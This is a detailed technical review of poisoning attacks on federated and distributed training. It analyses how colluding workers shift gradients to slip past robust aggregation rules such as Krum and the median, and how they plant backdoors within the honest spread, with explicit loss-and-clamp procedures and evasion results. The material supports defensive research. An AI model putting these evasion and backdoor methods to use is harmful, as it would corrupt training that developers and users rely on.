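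The strength of that attack is unclear because Tripathi and colleagues do not give the value of c and describe σ as the variance of the honest updates. If their program also used the variance, the shift was far smaller than ALIE's, as in *byzantine gas*. Krum was also so inaccurate on these data without an attack that an attack could hardly lower its accuracy further. We also cannot tell whether the robust rules amplified the shift, because the comparison does not include plain averaging. The results do show that a shift in ALIE's direction is not harmful at every size and in every setting.

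### Why the server cannot simply average

The plain average does well against ALIE because it discards nothing, so the honest values on both sides of the mean stay in and the colluders get weight only in proportion to their number. Robust rules may do more harm than good in some other cases too. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues that they are too conservative for weak but practical attacks, such as corrupted labels. In the MNIST results in the table above, however, label flipping reduced the plain average to 67.7%, while the four robust rules listed stayed above 76%. Some other robust rules in the same experiment did no better than the plain average.

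The decisive objection to plain averaging is that large corruptions ruin it. Random noise from three of ten workers reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.4%, no better than guessing among ten classes. In Parsa and colleagues' MNIST experiment, its accuracy fell to 10% when 30% of the workers reversed their gradients. A faulty machine can have the same effect without any attacker. The trimmed mean also failed against noise, but this must have been only because the experiment trimmed fewer than three values from each end. Trimming three would have removed every extreme value that three attackers could send.

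Attackers do not have to guess whether the server averages. Baruch and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which one corrupted worker sends a huge gradient and the rest send the shifted one. The huge gradient ruins the update if the server averages, while a robust rule discards it but leaves the shifted ones. If 12 of 51 workers are corrupted, using one to send the huge gradient leaves 11 copies of the shifted one, and the largest shift at which Krum still chooses a copy falls only from 1.36σ to 1.32σ.

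A server can also average by default and reduce a worker's weight only when its update is clearly abnormal, as Al-Masri does in FedTether. The server measures each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and compares it with the typical distance in that round. Updates within a wide tolerance keep their full weight, and the weight of the others falls exponentially. FedTether reached 68.5% under ALIE and 72.4% under noise, close to the best existing rule in both cases.

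The tolerance also lets colluders use larger shifts. Under FedTether's settings, a worker keeps full weight until its squared distance exceeds a threshold of at least 2.5 times the typical one. In the idealised case, 12 colluders among 51 workers could therefore shift their gradients by about 2σ without losing weight and move the average by nearly 0.5σ, about as far as they can move the trimmed mean. Al-Masri did not test this, and leaves colluding attackers and attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

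## What fraction of workers is enough

Most of the calculations so far used 12 colluders among 51 workers. "Enough" attackers can mean the number that makes a rule fail completely, or the usually smaller number that does a given amount of damage while the rule still works as designed.

### Breakdown and damage

The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the smallest fraction of Byzantine workers that can make its output arbitrarily bad. A single worker is enough for the plain average. With the median of 51 values, 26 colluders can set the output to any number, but 25 can raise it no higher than the largest of the 26 honest values, about 2σ above the honest mean.

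Krum breaks down with 25 colluders among 51 workers, one short of a majority. If the colluders know the honest mean and all send the same vector, the largest shift at which Krum still chooses that vector rises from 1.36σ with 12 colluders to 4.9σ with 24. With 25, the denominator in the formula for this limit, n − 2m − 1, is zero, and there is no limit. Krum then scores each vector by its distances to its 24 nearest neighbours, and each colluder's vector has 24 identical copies, so its score is zero wherever the colluders place it.

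Damage starts well below these points. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, studied smooth loss functions whose gradients grow with the distance from the minimum loss. They proved that in the worst case no gradient-based training algorithm can bring the excess loss below the order of

(m/n) · G²/c,

where G² is the limit on V_data, the variance due to heterogeneous data, and c measures how quickly the gradient grows. The error is proportional to the fraction of attackers, with no safe threshold, until the fraction reaches one half and the error can become arbitrarily large. The bound holds even for attackers who can only alter their training data and must compute their gradients honestly.

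If all workers' data are alike, G is zero and attackers can only delay training. The number of rounds needed to average out the sampling noise grows in proportion to (1 + m)/n, so 12 attackers among 51 workers make it 13 times as large. Farhadkhani and colleagues matched these limits with an algorithm that combines the trimmed mean with worker momentum, so their guarantee does not cover the memoryless rules that the ALIE attack targets.

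### Why the damaging fraction varies

The table extends the earlier calculation for idealised workers to other numbers of colluders among 51. The second column gives the largest shift under the corrected formula. The next three columns show how far each rule's output moves when colluders who know the honest mean shift their gradients by 1σ. The last column gives the largest z at which Krum still selects a copy when the colluders must estimate the mean from their own gradients.

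| Colluders | Corrected z_max | Average | Median | Trimmed mean, nearest n − 2m | Krum's limit on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (6%) | 0.05 | 0.06σ | 0.08σ | 0.10σ | 0.87 |
| 5 (10%) | 0.11 | 0.10σ | 0.14σ | 0.19σ | 1.00 |
| 10 (20%) | 0.28 | 0.20σ | 0.31σ | 0.4σ | 1.22 |
| 12 (24%) | 0.36 | 0.24σ | 0.39σ | 0.5σ | 1.33 |
| 24 (47%) | 1.45 | 0.47σ | about 1σ | about 1σ | 4.9 |

The damage to the median and the trimmed mean grows steadily with the number of colluders. Krum outputs a single worker's vector, so three colluders can already move its output by up to 0.87σ. Extra colluders help the attack mainly by improving the estimate of the mean and lowering one another's Krum scores.

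A given shift does more harm when the variance-to-norm ratio is higher. At a ratio of 100, a shift of 0.1σ matches the length of the mean gradient, and four colluders among 51 workers can move the median that far. At a ratio of 10, the shift must be about 0.32σ, which takes 11 colluders, and at a ratio of 4 it must be 0.5σ, which takes 15. The ratio usually rises during training, so a group that is too small to do much harm at the start may be large enough near the end.

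Results vary by task even when the rule, the attack and the fraction of attackers stay the same. With three attackers among ten workers, Al-Masri found that the median trailed the plain average by 1.4 points on MNIST, 12 on CIFAR-100 and 19 on CIFAR-10.

### The original curve and the headline claims

Baruch and colleagues varied the share of corrupted workers up to 25% on CIFAR-10, with z = 1 throughout. Corrupting 5% of workers reduced Krum's accuracy by 33%. They report that corrupting 10% did major damage to every rule except the plain average.

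Five percent of 51 workers is two or three. A relative drop of 33% leaves accuracy at about 40%, nearly twice what the network reached when every worker shifted its parameters by 1σ. Krum therefore probably selected a colluder's update in only some of the rounds. This fits the table, where three colluders who estimate the mean cannot quite use a shift of 1σ.

Part of the fall may also come from Krum itself, which can lower accuracy even without an attack. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and heterogeneous data. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum only 46.9%. Krum probably lowered accuracy less in the original experiment, where the workers' data were alike, but a fall measured against undefended training includes that loss.

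The result for 10% is easier to explain, because five colluders move the trimmed mean by about 0.19σ in the idealised calculation. That is close to the 0.2σ shift that reduced the plain average's accuracy by 28% in the original comparison of rules.

A shift of 1σ is far larger than the attack's formula gives for such small groups. The preprint's version gives 0.12σ for three colluders and 0.22σ for five, and the corrected version gives about half as much. The low fractions in the curve therefore show that the aggregation rules accept, or fail to neutralise, shifts well beyond the formula's range, but not what colluders could achieve by following the formula.

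In the abstract of their preprint, Baruch and colleagues claim that corrupting 20% of workers is enough to degrade a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. In the preprint's experiments, only the models trained with Krum and Bulyan lost that much accuracy with 20% of workers corrupted. In the published version's abstract, they claim a 50% degradation with less than 25% of workers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

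For MNIST, this claim is much stronger than any result in the preprint. Even when all 51 workers shifted their parameters by 1.5σ, the network lost only 19% of its best accuracy. Fewer than a quarter of the workers could cause a larger loss only if the aggregation rule added substantial damage of its own, or if the shift or the training setup was different.

Both networks in the preprint were small, and without an attack the CIFAR-10 network was 27 percentage points less accurate than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues trained with plain averaging. The curve is good evidence that a few colluders can matter, but it does not establish 10% or 20% of workers as a threshold for other networks.

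### Measurements on larger models

Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, tested much smaller shifts on larger networks. They used 25 simulated workers, five of them Byzantine, and divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among the honest ones. The workers sent momentum vectors, which the server bucketed in pairs and then combined with an approximate geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors being combined.

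Their version of ALIE shifts the honest mean by only 0.1σ. A second attack shifts each coordinate by about 0.45σ against the sign of its honest mean, so the attackers must know the signs. This shift is small enough to hide within the spread of honest gradients. The table gives test accuracy in percent when the server scales its whole combined vector to a fixed length before taking a step, and when it uses only the signs of the vector's entries.

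| Network and step | No attack | ALIE, 0.1σ | Against the mean, 0.45σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fixed length | 49.0 | 34.4 | 30.4 |
| ResNet-18, signs only | 54.3 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| ViT-Tiny, fixed length | 42.4 | 42.5 | 32.9 |
| ViT-Tiny, signs only | 46.2 | 45.8 | 35.0 |

The same share of attackers using the same ALIE shift lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 11 to 15 points and had practically no effect on ViT-Tiny. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 11 million parameters, and ViT-Tiny is a transformer with 5 million.

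The choice of optimiser mattered even more. The Muon optimiser adjusts the update to each weight matrix to have roughly equal strength in all directions. With Muon, ResNet-18 reached 88.0% accuracy without an attack and 74.0% under the shift against the mean. Under ALIE, accuracy on its worst class fell only from 72.4% to 69.5%.

Malinovsky and colleagues also varied the fraction of attackers, using a weak inner-product attack that sends −0.1 times the honest mean. With Muon and very heterogeneous data, ResNet-18's accuracy was 83.9% with five attackers among 25 workers and 69.1% with eight. When the workers' data were more alike, accuracy with eight attackers was 87% to 90%. Some of the drop on heterogeneous data may come from pairing workers, because eight attackers can contaminate 8 of the 13 groups and leave the server without an honest majority.

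For language, they trained a 38-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with seven honest workers and two attackers. They measured perplexity per byte, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model's predictions leave for the next byte. After 300 rounds with ordinary gradient steps, perplexity was 11.62 without attackers and 11.63 under ALIE with a shift of 0.1σ. With Muon, it was 2.55 without attackers and 2.71 under the same attack. Two other attacks gave almost the same figure for Muon, so much of that rise may come from having seven honest workers instead of the nine in the run without attackers.

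In a longer test that kept the number of honest workers fixed, the attackers shifted each coordinate by about 0.26σ against the sign of its mean. After 1,200 rounds, perplexity with Muon was 1.920, compared with 1.875 without an attack. With AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, it was 2.345, compared with 2.268. Ordinary gradient steps did much worse even without an attack, reaching 5.04, and the attack increased this to 6.68. Attackers making up 22% of the workers therefore did little damage under the two better optimisers. These attackers saw the honest workers' messages, and all the workers were simulated, so the experiment does not reproduce the conditions of training that anyone can join, such as that of Covenant-72B.

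In a replication at the original scale, ALIE did far less damage than in the published headline result. *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (2026) reports results for a small network trained on MNIST by 51 clients, 24% of them Byzantine. ALIE lowered the best accuracy from 85.8% to 80.0% with Krum, from 86.9% to 83.8% with Multi-Krum, and by only 1.0 to 1.5 points with the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. It also increased the time Krum took to reach 80% accuracy from 314 seconds to 643.

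At higher fractions of attackers, the damage can grow suddenly. In Al-Masri's CIFAR-10 experiment with ten workers, adding a fourth attacker reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy from 38.7% to 14.8% and the median's from 49.2% to 31.8%. Four attackers among ten workers are still a minority, but they violate Krum's requirement that 2m + 2 be less than n, where m is the number of attackers and n is the number of workers.

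### Which fractions are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most research assumes far too many attackers. Attack papers assume that up to 25% of clients are malicious, and defence papers assume up to 50%. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million compromised phones. They consider the practical upper limit to be 0.01% of clients if attackers control what a device sends, and 0.1% if they can only alter its training data.

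Their argument rests mainly on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into their operating systems, rent access to an undetected botnet, or compromise a popular app. At $25 per phone, 25% of the installations, or 250 million phones, would cost over $6 billion, while 0.01%, or 100,000 phones, would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone who controlled so many phones could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of the installations, but would probably control the server as well.

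Shejwalkar and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with the server choosing 25 to 50 in each round. When 1% of the clients were compromised, robust rules lost less than one point of accuracy in most settings. To test whether slow poisoning would eventually succeed, they ran their strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected.

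Their evidence about plain averaging is less clear. With 0.01% of clients compromised on FEMNIST, their introduction reports that accuracy fell by ten points, but their results section reports a fall of about two. Either way, the attackers sent enormous updates, so the figures do not measure the effect of hidden shifts.

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, agree that compromising a large share of millions of genuine clients is unrealistic, but propose registering fake ones instead. Each fake client sends a greatly enlarged update pointing towards a model with low accuracy. The attack substantially reduced accuracy even when the server used classical defences or limited the length of updates. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) calls this threat realistic and places it among the cheaper attacks.

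Fake clients make a large fraction of malicious workers more plausible, but they do not automatically make ALIE possible. The attacker still needs data like the honest workers' to estimate the mean and spread of their gradients, and a simulated phone has no user producing such data. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider who cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning. But when a project lets anyone join training by design, an attacker's share of the workers depends largely on how much computing power the attacker can afford.

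Mouri and colleagues instead point to malware spread through malicious apps or software updates, which their XFED attack assumes. They cite Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment. These cases show that hidden software can spread widely or reach protected machines. None of them involved poisoning a model, and they do not show why an attacker would choose poisoning over fraud.

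When only a few institutions train a model together, attackers can control a large fraction of the workers without a botnet, since two hospitals out of ten are 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that such organisations sign contracts and maintain their systems professionally, so several would have to collude in breach of contract, or one would have to hack the others and keep its access throughout training.

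The attack's formula also allows only a small shift when so few workers collude. The corrected z_max is zero for two colluders among ten workers and for one among five. Krum is still vulnerable, because it would choose one of the colluders' identical gradients at shifts of up to about 1.18σ if they knew the honest mean.

### How client sampling changes the fraction

When the server picks a few clients at random in each round, the fraction of attackers varies from round to round. If K of N clients are compromised and the server picks n, the chance of getting exactly k attackers follows the hypergeometric distribution:

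P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 100 compromised clients among 1,000 and a sample of 50, the expected number of attackers is five. The chance of 12 or more, which is 24% of the sample, is about 0.25%, or one round in 400. Twelve is also one more than Bulyan tolerates among 50 workers.

The chance that a round's sample of 50 clients includes 12 or more attackers depends strongly on the overall share of compromised clients. If 20% of the 1,000 clients are compromised, this happens in about 29% of rounds. At 5%, it happens about once in half a million rounds, and at 1% it cannot happen because there are only ten attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% practical, and at that share a sample of 50 from a very large population contains even one attacker in only about one round in 200.

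ALIE's damage accumulates over many rounds, so the attackers' average share of the sampled clients matters most. An occasional round with many attackers matters less than it would for an attack that can ruin the model in one step. If the server averages updates, colluders who make up 10% of all clients shift the update by an average of 0.1zσ per round, however many clients it samples. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference, except when attackers sent huge updates to a server that averaged.

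Sampling can still push a rule past its breakdown point. Al-Masri ran a test that sampled 20 of 50 clients per round, where 15 of the 50 were attackers. Multi-Krum can tolerate eight attackers among 20, and by the formula above, nine or more appear in about 6% of rounds. Its final accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.8 points between runs, which Al-Masri attributes to the changing number of attackers.

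A server could allow for the worst rounds by setting m higher, but *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a rule set to tolerate more attackers can perform worse when few or none are present. For example, with 50 clients and m = 12, a trimmed mean that keeps the n − 2m values nearest to the median discards 24 values per coordinate in every round, even when every client is honest.

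## Planting a backdoor within the honest spread

An attack that ruins the model's accuracy alerts the server. Baruch and colleagues consider such attacks uninteresting because the server can block groups of workers until training recovers, and the attacker gains nothing afterwards. One of their NeurIPS reviewers disagreed, since a company might well profit from spoiling a competitor's training. A backdoor is less likely to alert the server because the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's chosen output only on inputs with a trigger, such as a bright square in one corner of an image.

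The colluders can set each parameter j to any value within zσ_j of its honest mean. The ALIE attack described so far always uses the same extreme point of that range. To plant a backdoor, they search the rest of the range for parameters that also produce their chosen output.

### The loss and the clamp

In this attack, workers send updated parameters, so μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of parameter j across the workers' models. In every round, the colluders do the following:

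1. As before, they estimate μ_j and σ_j from their own honest results.
2. Starting from the mean parameters, they train on trigger inputs with the loss α · ℓ_backdoor + (1 − α) · ℓ_Δ.
3. They clamp each resulting parameter v_j to the range μ_j ± z_max σ_j, and all send the same vector.

The term ℓ_backdoor is the usual training loss, computed on trigger inputs with the attacker's labels. The term ℓ_Δ penalises distance from the mean:

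ℓ_Δ = Σ_j [ (v_j − μ_j) / max(z_max σ_j, 0.00001) ]².

Suppose a parameter has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.05, and the colluders allow a deviation of 0.2 standard deviations. The allowed range is then 0.49 to 0.51. The penalty is 0.25 for moving the parameter to 0.505 and 9 for moving it to 0.53. For a parameter with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty for the same move of 0.03 is only 0.09. Training therefore puts the backdoor mainly into parameters whose values vary widely among honest workers. If the first parameter still ends at 0.53, the clamp returns it to 0.51. Without the penalty, the clamp could remove changes the backdoor needs.

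The constant 0.00001 prevents division by a number close to zero when the honest workers agree closely. The weight α sets the balance, and Baruch and colleagues recommend the smallest α that still plants the backdoor. The loss has no term for accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the colluders rely on staying near the honest mean to preserve it.

### The original results

Baruch and colleagues used 12 colluders among 51 workers, set both α and z to 0.2, and trained on the backdoor for five extra rounds after each round. The corrected formula gives a maximum shift of 0.36σ for a group of this size, so these experiments stay within that limit, unlike the attacks on accuracy at 1σ and 1.5σ.

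In one version, the backdoor was a single training image that the model was meant to assign to the next class in order. The model did so more than 95% of the time, including in the rounds with the best overall accuracy. In the other version, the colluders drew 1,000 random images per round, set the 5 × 5 pixels in the upper left corner to full brightness and labelled all the images as class 0. The table gives the best accuracy on ordinary inputs for both versions and, for the second, the percentage of new images with the pattern that the model assigned to class 0.

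| Rule | MNIST, single image | MNIST, pattern | MNIST, pattern success | CIFAR-10, single image | CIFAR-10, pattern | CIFAR-10, pattern success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1 | 96.1 | – | 59.6 | 59.6 | – |
| Plain average | 95.4 | 96.0 | 36.9 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.4 | 95.3 | 100 | 57.9 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.3 | 95.2 | 100 | 54.4 | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 95.3 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 51.9 | 84.3 |

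The robust rules preserve most or all of a shift this small, whereas the plain average reduces a 0.2σ shift to about 0.05σ. With the plain average, the pattern backdoor had no visible effect on CIFAR-10, as the model assigned images with the pattern to class 0 about as often as expected without a backdoor, given that about one image in ten belongs to that class.

But the protection depends on the attackers' choice of z. When Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the pattern worked on every image under plain averaging, and accuracy on ordinary images was 95.6%. At z = 1, the average moves by up to 0.24σ, about as far as the robust rules move at z = 0.2. The robust rules did worse on ordinary inputs in that run, so one setting may not suit every server.

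The backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the pattern backdoor lowered it from 59.6% by 4.0 points with the trimmed mean, 7.1 with Krum and 7.7 with Bulyan. These are relative drops of 7%, 12% and 13%, though the preprint's text gives 15% for Bulyan. Part of the drop probably comes from the rules themselves, because the 59.6% was measured without a defence. In the abstract of the published version, Baruch and colleagues claim backdoors "without hurting the accuracy" on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which understates the CIFAR-10 drops in the preprint. They acknowledge some degradation on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but do not give its size in the abstract.

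### Scaled-up backdoors in federated learning

The loss adapts one that Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), where a single participant could replace the whole model. Each update counted for one hundredth of the next model, so the attacker trained a backdoored model and multiplied its update by 100. A single such update made an image classifier label cars with an unusual feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds almost every time. For servers that inspect updates, they added a penalty to the attacker's loss for whatever the server's detector measures, and called this method constrain-and-scale.

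Their attack relied on heterogeneous data to hide its updates, because a server meant to learn from unusual users must accept unusual updates. Baruch and colleagues argue that the attack therefore fails when all workers draw from the same data. That seems right for a server that filters updates, but an update scaled up a hundredfold dominates a plain average whatever data the honest workers have.

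Bagdasaryan and colleagues also noted that an attacker doesn't need scaling against Krum. Because Krum outputs one worker's model, the attacker can submit a backdoored model close to the current global one. In a single round with 1,000 participants, an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of them could get Krum to choose the backdoored model with high probability. Hiding a backdoor near the centre therefore predates ALIE, in which Baruch and colleagues added a range for each parameter, measured from the workers' own spread. They showed that this range is enough to plant a backdoor even when all workers' data are alike.

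### Backdoors trained to resemble honest updates

Two experiments from 2026 test newer versions of the idea. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) simulates 100 clients with unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data. Ten clients take part in each round, three of them malicious. The attackers know that the server uses Krum but see no honest updates. They train six clean models on their own data, varying the learning rate and the length of training, and use the updates as stand-ins for the honest clients' updates. They then train on the backdoor, continue training with a penalty on the distance to the nearest stand-ins, and pull the update towards the most central stand-in if it lies too far away. The table compares this attack, Krum-Proxy, with the two older methods. Each cell gives the backdoor's success rate, then accuracy on ordinary images, both in percent.

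| Rule | Scaled-up backdoor | Constrain-and-scale | Krum-Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.5 / 92.2 | 100 / 92.7 | 95.6 / 94.4 |
| Krum | 7.9 / 84.0 | 76.0 / 71.3 | 100 / 91.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 5.4 / 94.4 | 99.5 / 93.0 | 99.7 / 93.1 |

Krum blocks the scaled-up update but not the one shaped to resemble its neighbours. Replacing the six varied stand-ins with one fixed reference lowered the attack's average success rate over the run from 88% to 76%. With a single malicious client per round, the attack still reached 98% success. It also reached 98% against the trimmed mean, which it was not designed to defeat.

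Krum chose a malicious update in 29 of the run's 100 rounds, close to the 30 expected by chance when three of ten clients are malicious. So Krum-Proxy's updates blend in with the honest ones, but Krum does not favour them the way it favours ALIE's identical copies in the idealised calculation.

In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used triggers that could occur in a real scene: sunglasses on a face, and a small blue cap above a stop sign. Two of eight clients were malicious, and their loss penalised distance from the current global model, weighting every parameter equally. With Multi-Krum on traffic signs, the backdoor worked on 98.4% of triggered images, compared with 63.4% for ordinary training on poisoned data. The attack also forces the network to represent clean and triggered images differently and avoids changing the parameters that matter most for clean images,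 so staying close to the global model may explain only part of the gain.

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that runs many backdoor attacks and defences under common conditions, reports that popular attacks perform worse than their original papers claimed, and that malicious clients often need so much extra computation that a deadline could exclude them. In one test by Herath and colleagues, an epoch took a malicious client 1.57 seconds and an honest one 0.58, though they argue that an attacker can use faster hardware. The colluding clients in Baruch and colleagues' attack would have to fit five extra rounds of training and an exchange of parameters into the time the server allows.

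### Whether the server would notice

A server that measures accuracy on clean test data can detect a backdoor only through the drop in accuracy it causes. Baruch and colleagues argue that even the drop on CIFAR-10 would not raise suspicion when the task is new and the expected accuracy is unknown. Their argument is stronger when the server uses a robust rule, because the rule itself can lower accuracy. With no attacker present, a median-based rule reduced the accuracy of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor from 19.3% to 16.2%.

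A server can detect the attack more easily if it has a comparable clean run. For this reference, Herath and colleagues trained with only the six honest clients. Under Multi-Krum, the attack lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 79.5% for one network that classified hair colour, and from 96.3% to 92.5% on traffic signs. Both drops are large enough to notice. For a second network on the hair-colour task, accuracy fell only from 81.6% to 80.9%. With plain averaging, that network's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.0%, probably because the malicious clients also contributed clean images.

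Sudden drops in accuracy might reveal an attack sooner than the final accuracy would. Under Krum-Proxy, accuracy fell below 75% in six of the rounds after the backdoor had taken hold, but ended near 92%. Without an attack-free run for comparison, it is unclear how many such drops Krum would have produced on these uneven data anyway.

### After the attackers leave

The 95% figure for the single-image backdoor was measured under continuous attack. All 12 colluders took part in every round, and Baruch and colleagues did not test what happens after the colluders stop. This hardly matters in their setup, because the server keeps the parameters from its most accurate round, but it would matter if the server later blocked the colluders or went on training the model without them.

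Bagdasaryan and colleagues tracked backdoors after a single attack. The success rate started close to 100% and then declined. How quickly it declined depended on the trigger and on when the attack took place. A fairly weak word-prediction backdoor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted early in training vanished quickly because honest updates were still large and overwrote them. Those planted near convergence lasted much longer because honest updates by then mostly cancelled out. Backdoors with rare triggers also outlasted those with common triggers, which are more likely to appear in honest workers' data and be corrected during training.

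By this reasoning, a backdoor triggered by a bright square that no honest image contains should last fairly well, particularly if the colluders stay until late in training. The clamp does not prevent this, because it only limits how far the colluders deviate from the honest mean in one round, and the model can still move far over many rounds. But these are inferences from a different attack, which used a single, far larger update.

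Krum-Proxy offers a little direct evidence that a backdoor can survive honest updates. The backdoor's success rate was above 90% in 63 rounds, but Krum chose a malicious update in only 29. If both counts come from the same run, the backdoor was intact after at least 34 rounds in which the server adopted an honest client's update. However, the attackers never withdrew, so the test covers only short gaps between malicious updates.

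Other authors treat the fading of a backdoor as a weakness. According to *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually disappear from the model, and repeated attacks by several clients work better. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also lists limited persistence as a difficulty, and describes Chameleon, an attack designed to keep the backdoor working after the attackers stop participating.

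### What convergence guarantees leave open

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that Byzantine-tolerant rules aim at "convergence (but not integrity)". The convergence proofs for these rules bound the loss on the honest workers' data, or the norm of its gradient. Triggered inputs are rare or absent in those data, so the bound does not constrain the model's output on them. A backdoor attacker also wants training to converge, because a model that fails to train is unlikely to be deployed.

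*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows how large the gap can be between a model's error on ordinary examples and its error on altered ones, although its experiment involves a single trainer with poisoned data instead of colluding workers. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the model misclassified 1% of its training examples. When the researchers counted an example as wrong if some permitted alteration could make the model misclassify it, the error was 100%.

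Nor does it help enough to know that the parameters are close to those of a clean model. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves this for a linear classifier with normally distributed inputs. Let θ be the best parameters for clean data, and let the trigger add t · v to the input, where v has length 1 and is perpendicular to θ. An attacker who changes the parameters to θ + v/√t makes the trigger raise the classifier's score by

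t · v · (θ + v/√t) = √t.

For t = 10,000, the parameters move by 0.01 and the score rises by 100. As t grows, the parameters approach the clean optimum and the trigger works more reliably. Pixel brightness has a maximum, which limits the strength of a trigger in a real image, so a backdoor in an image classifier needs a larger parameter change than this.

A guarantee would rule out planted backdoors if it ensured that training ended at exactly the same parameters as honest training. Some results come close to this when the loss has a single minimum and the honest workers have similar data. But neural networks usually have many parameter settings with almost the same loss on ordinary data, and the attacker needs only one of them to contain the backdoor.

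Changing the loss is more promising. In the experiment with 5% poisoned data, adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to mislead it, reduced the worst-case error from 100% to 13% but raised the ordinary error from 1% to 7%. The experiment had a single trainer, so it does not show whether honest workers could remove a backdoor this way while colluders renew it in every round, which is a harder problem.

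## How small shifts accumulate, and how worker momentum limits them

ALIE's shift keeps the same sign from round to round, while mini-batch noise changes direction. A defense can use this difference by keeping running averages over many rounds, but not if the server sees only one round's gradients at a time.

### Noise cancels over many rounds, but a steady shift does not

The one-parameter model that showed where a drifting model comes to rest also shows how long it takes to get there. Let the loss be (c/2)(x − x*)², where c is the curvature and x* the best value. In each round the server follows the true gradient c(x − x*), plus a constant shift b, plus random noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. If training starts at x* with learning rate γ, then after t rounds the shift has moved the parameter by

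(b/c) · (1 − (1 − γc)^t),

and the noise has scattered it with a standard deviation of

s · √( γ · (1 − (1 − γc)^(2t)) / (c(2 − γc)) ).

The table gives both distances for s = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1.

| Rounds | Shift, γ = 0.1 | Noise, γ = 0.1 | Shift, γ = 0.01 | Noise, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 0.21 |
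| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.71 | 5.0 | 0.22 |

After one round, the noise has typically moved the parameter twice as far as the shift has. After 100 rounds at the higher learning rate, the shift has moved it almost five times as far as the noise has. Training then settles at a distance b/c = 5 from the optimum. Reducing the learning rate tenfold cuts the final noise by two thirds but does not change this distance.

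The model also allows a control experiment that Baruch and colleagues did not run. If the colluders chose the sign of their shift at random in each round, a shift of 0.5 would only add noise with a standard deviation of 0.35. Keeping the same sign in every round produces a displacement about 14 times that standard deviation.

For a neural network, the formula is a rough guide at best, because curvature differs between directions and changes during training. In ALIE, the shift b is also proportional to σ_j, the standard deviation of the honest gradients in coordinate j. If the model eventually fits every example, the differences between honest gradients disappear, so σ_j and the shift both fall to zero.

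### Why a server that ignores identities cannot reach the optimum

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that no aggregation rule can solve this problem if the server ignores which worker sent each gradient. Their theorem covers every training method whose result stays the same when the gradients are shuffled among the workers, separately in each round. All memoryless rules have this property. So does a server that averages its own past outputs, because it never links a worker's gradients across rounds.

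For any such method, there is a problem with curvature c on which the expected loss after T rounds exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

δV/c.

This error grows without limit as the loss gets flatter. Training for more rounds does not lower it, and larger batches lower it only in proportion to V.

The proof constructs two problems with different solutions that look the same to the server. Let q = δ/6.

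1. In problem A, all gradients are honest. Each worker sends cx with probability 1 − q and the much lower value cx − √(V/q) with probability q. The average gradient is cx − √(qV), so the optimum is at √(qV)/c.
2. In problem B, every honest worker always sends cx, so the optimum is at 0. In each round the attackers draw at random how many workers would have sent the rare value in problem A, and that many of them send it.
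3. As long as this number never exceeds m, the server receives the same values in both problems, apart from their order.
4. A method that ignores identities therefore returns the same x for both. That x is at least half the distance between the optima away from one of them, which costs at least qV/(8c), or δV/(48c), in loss.

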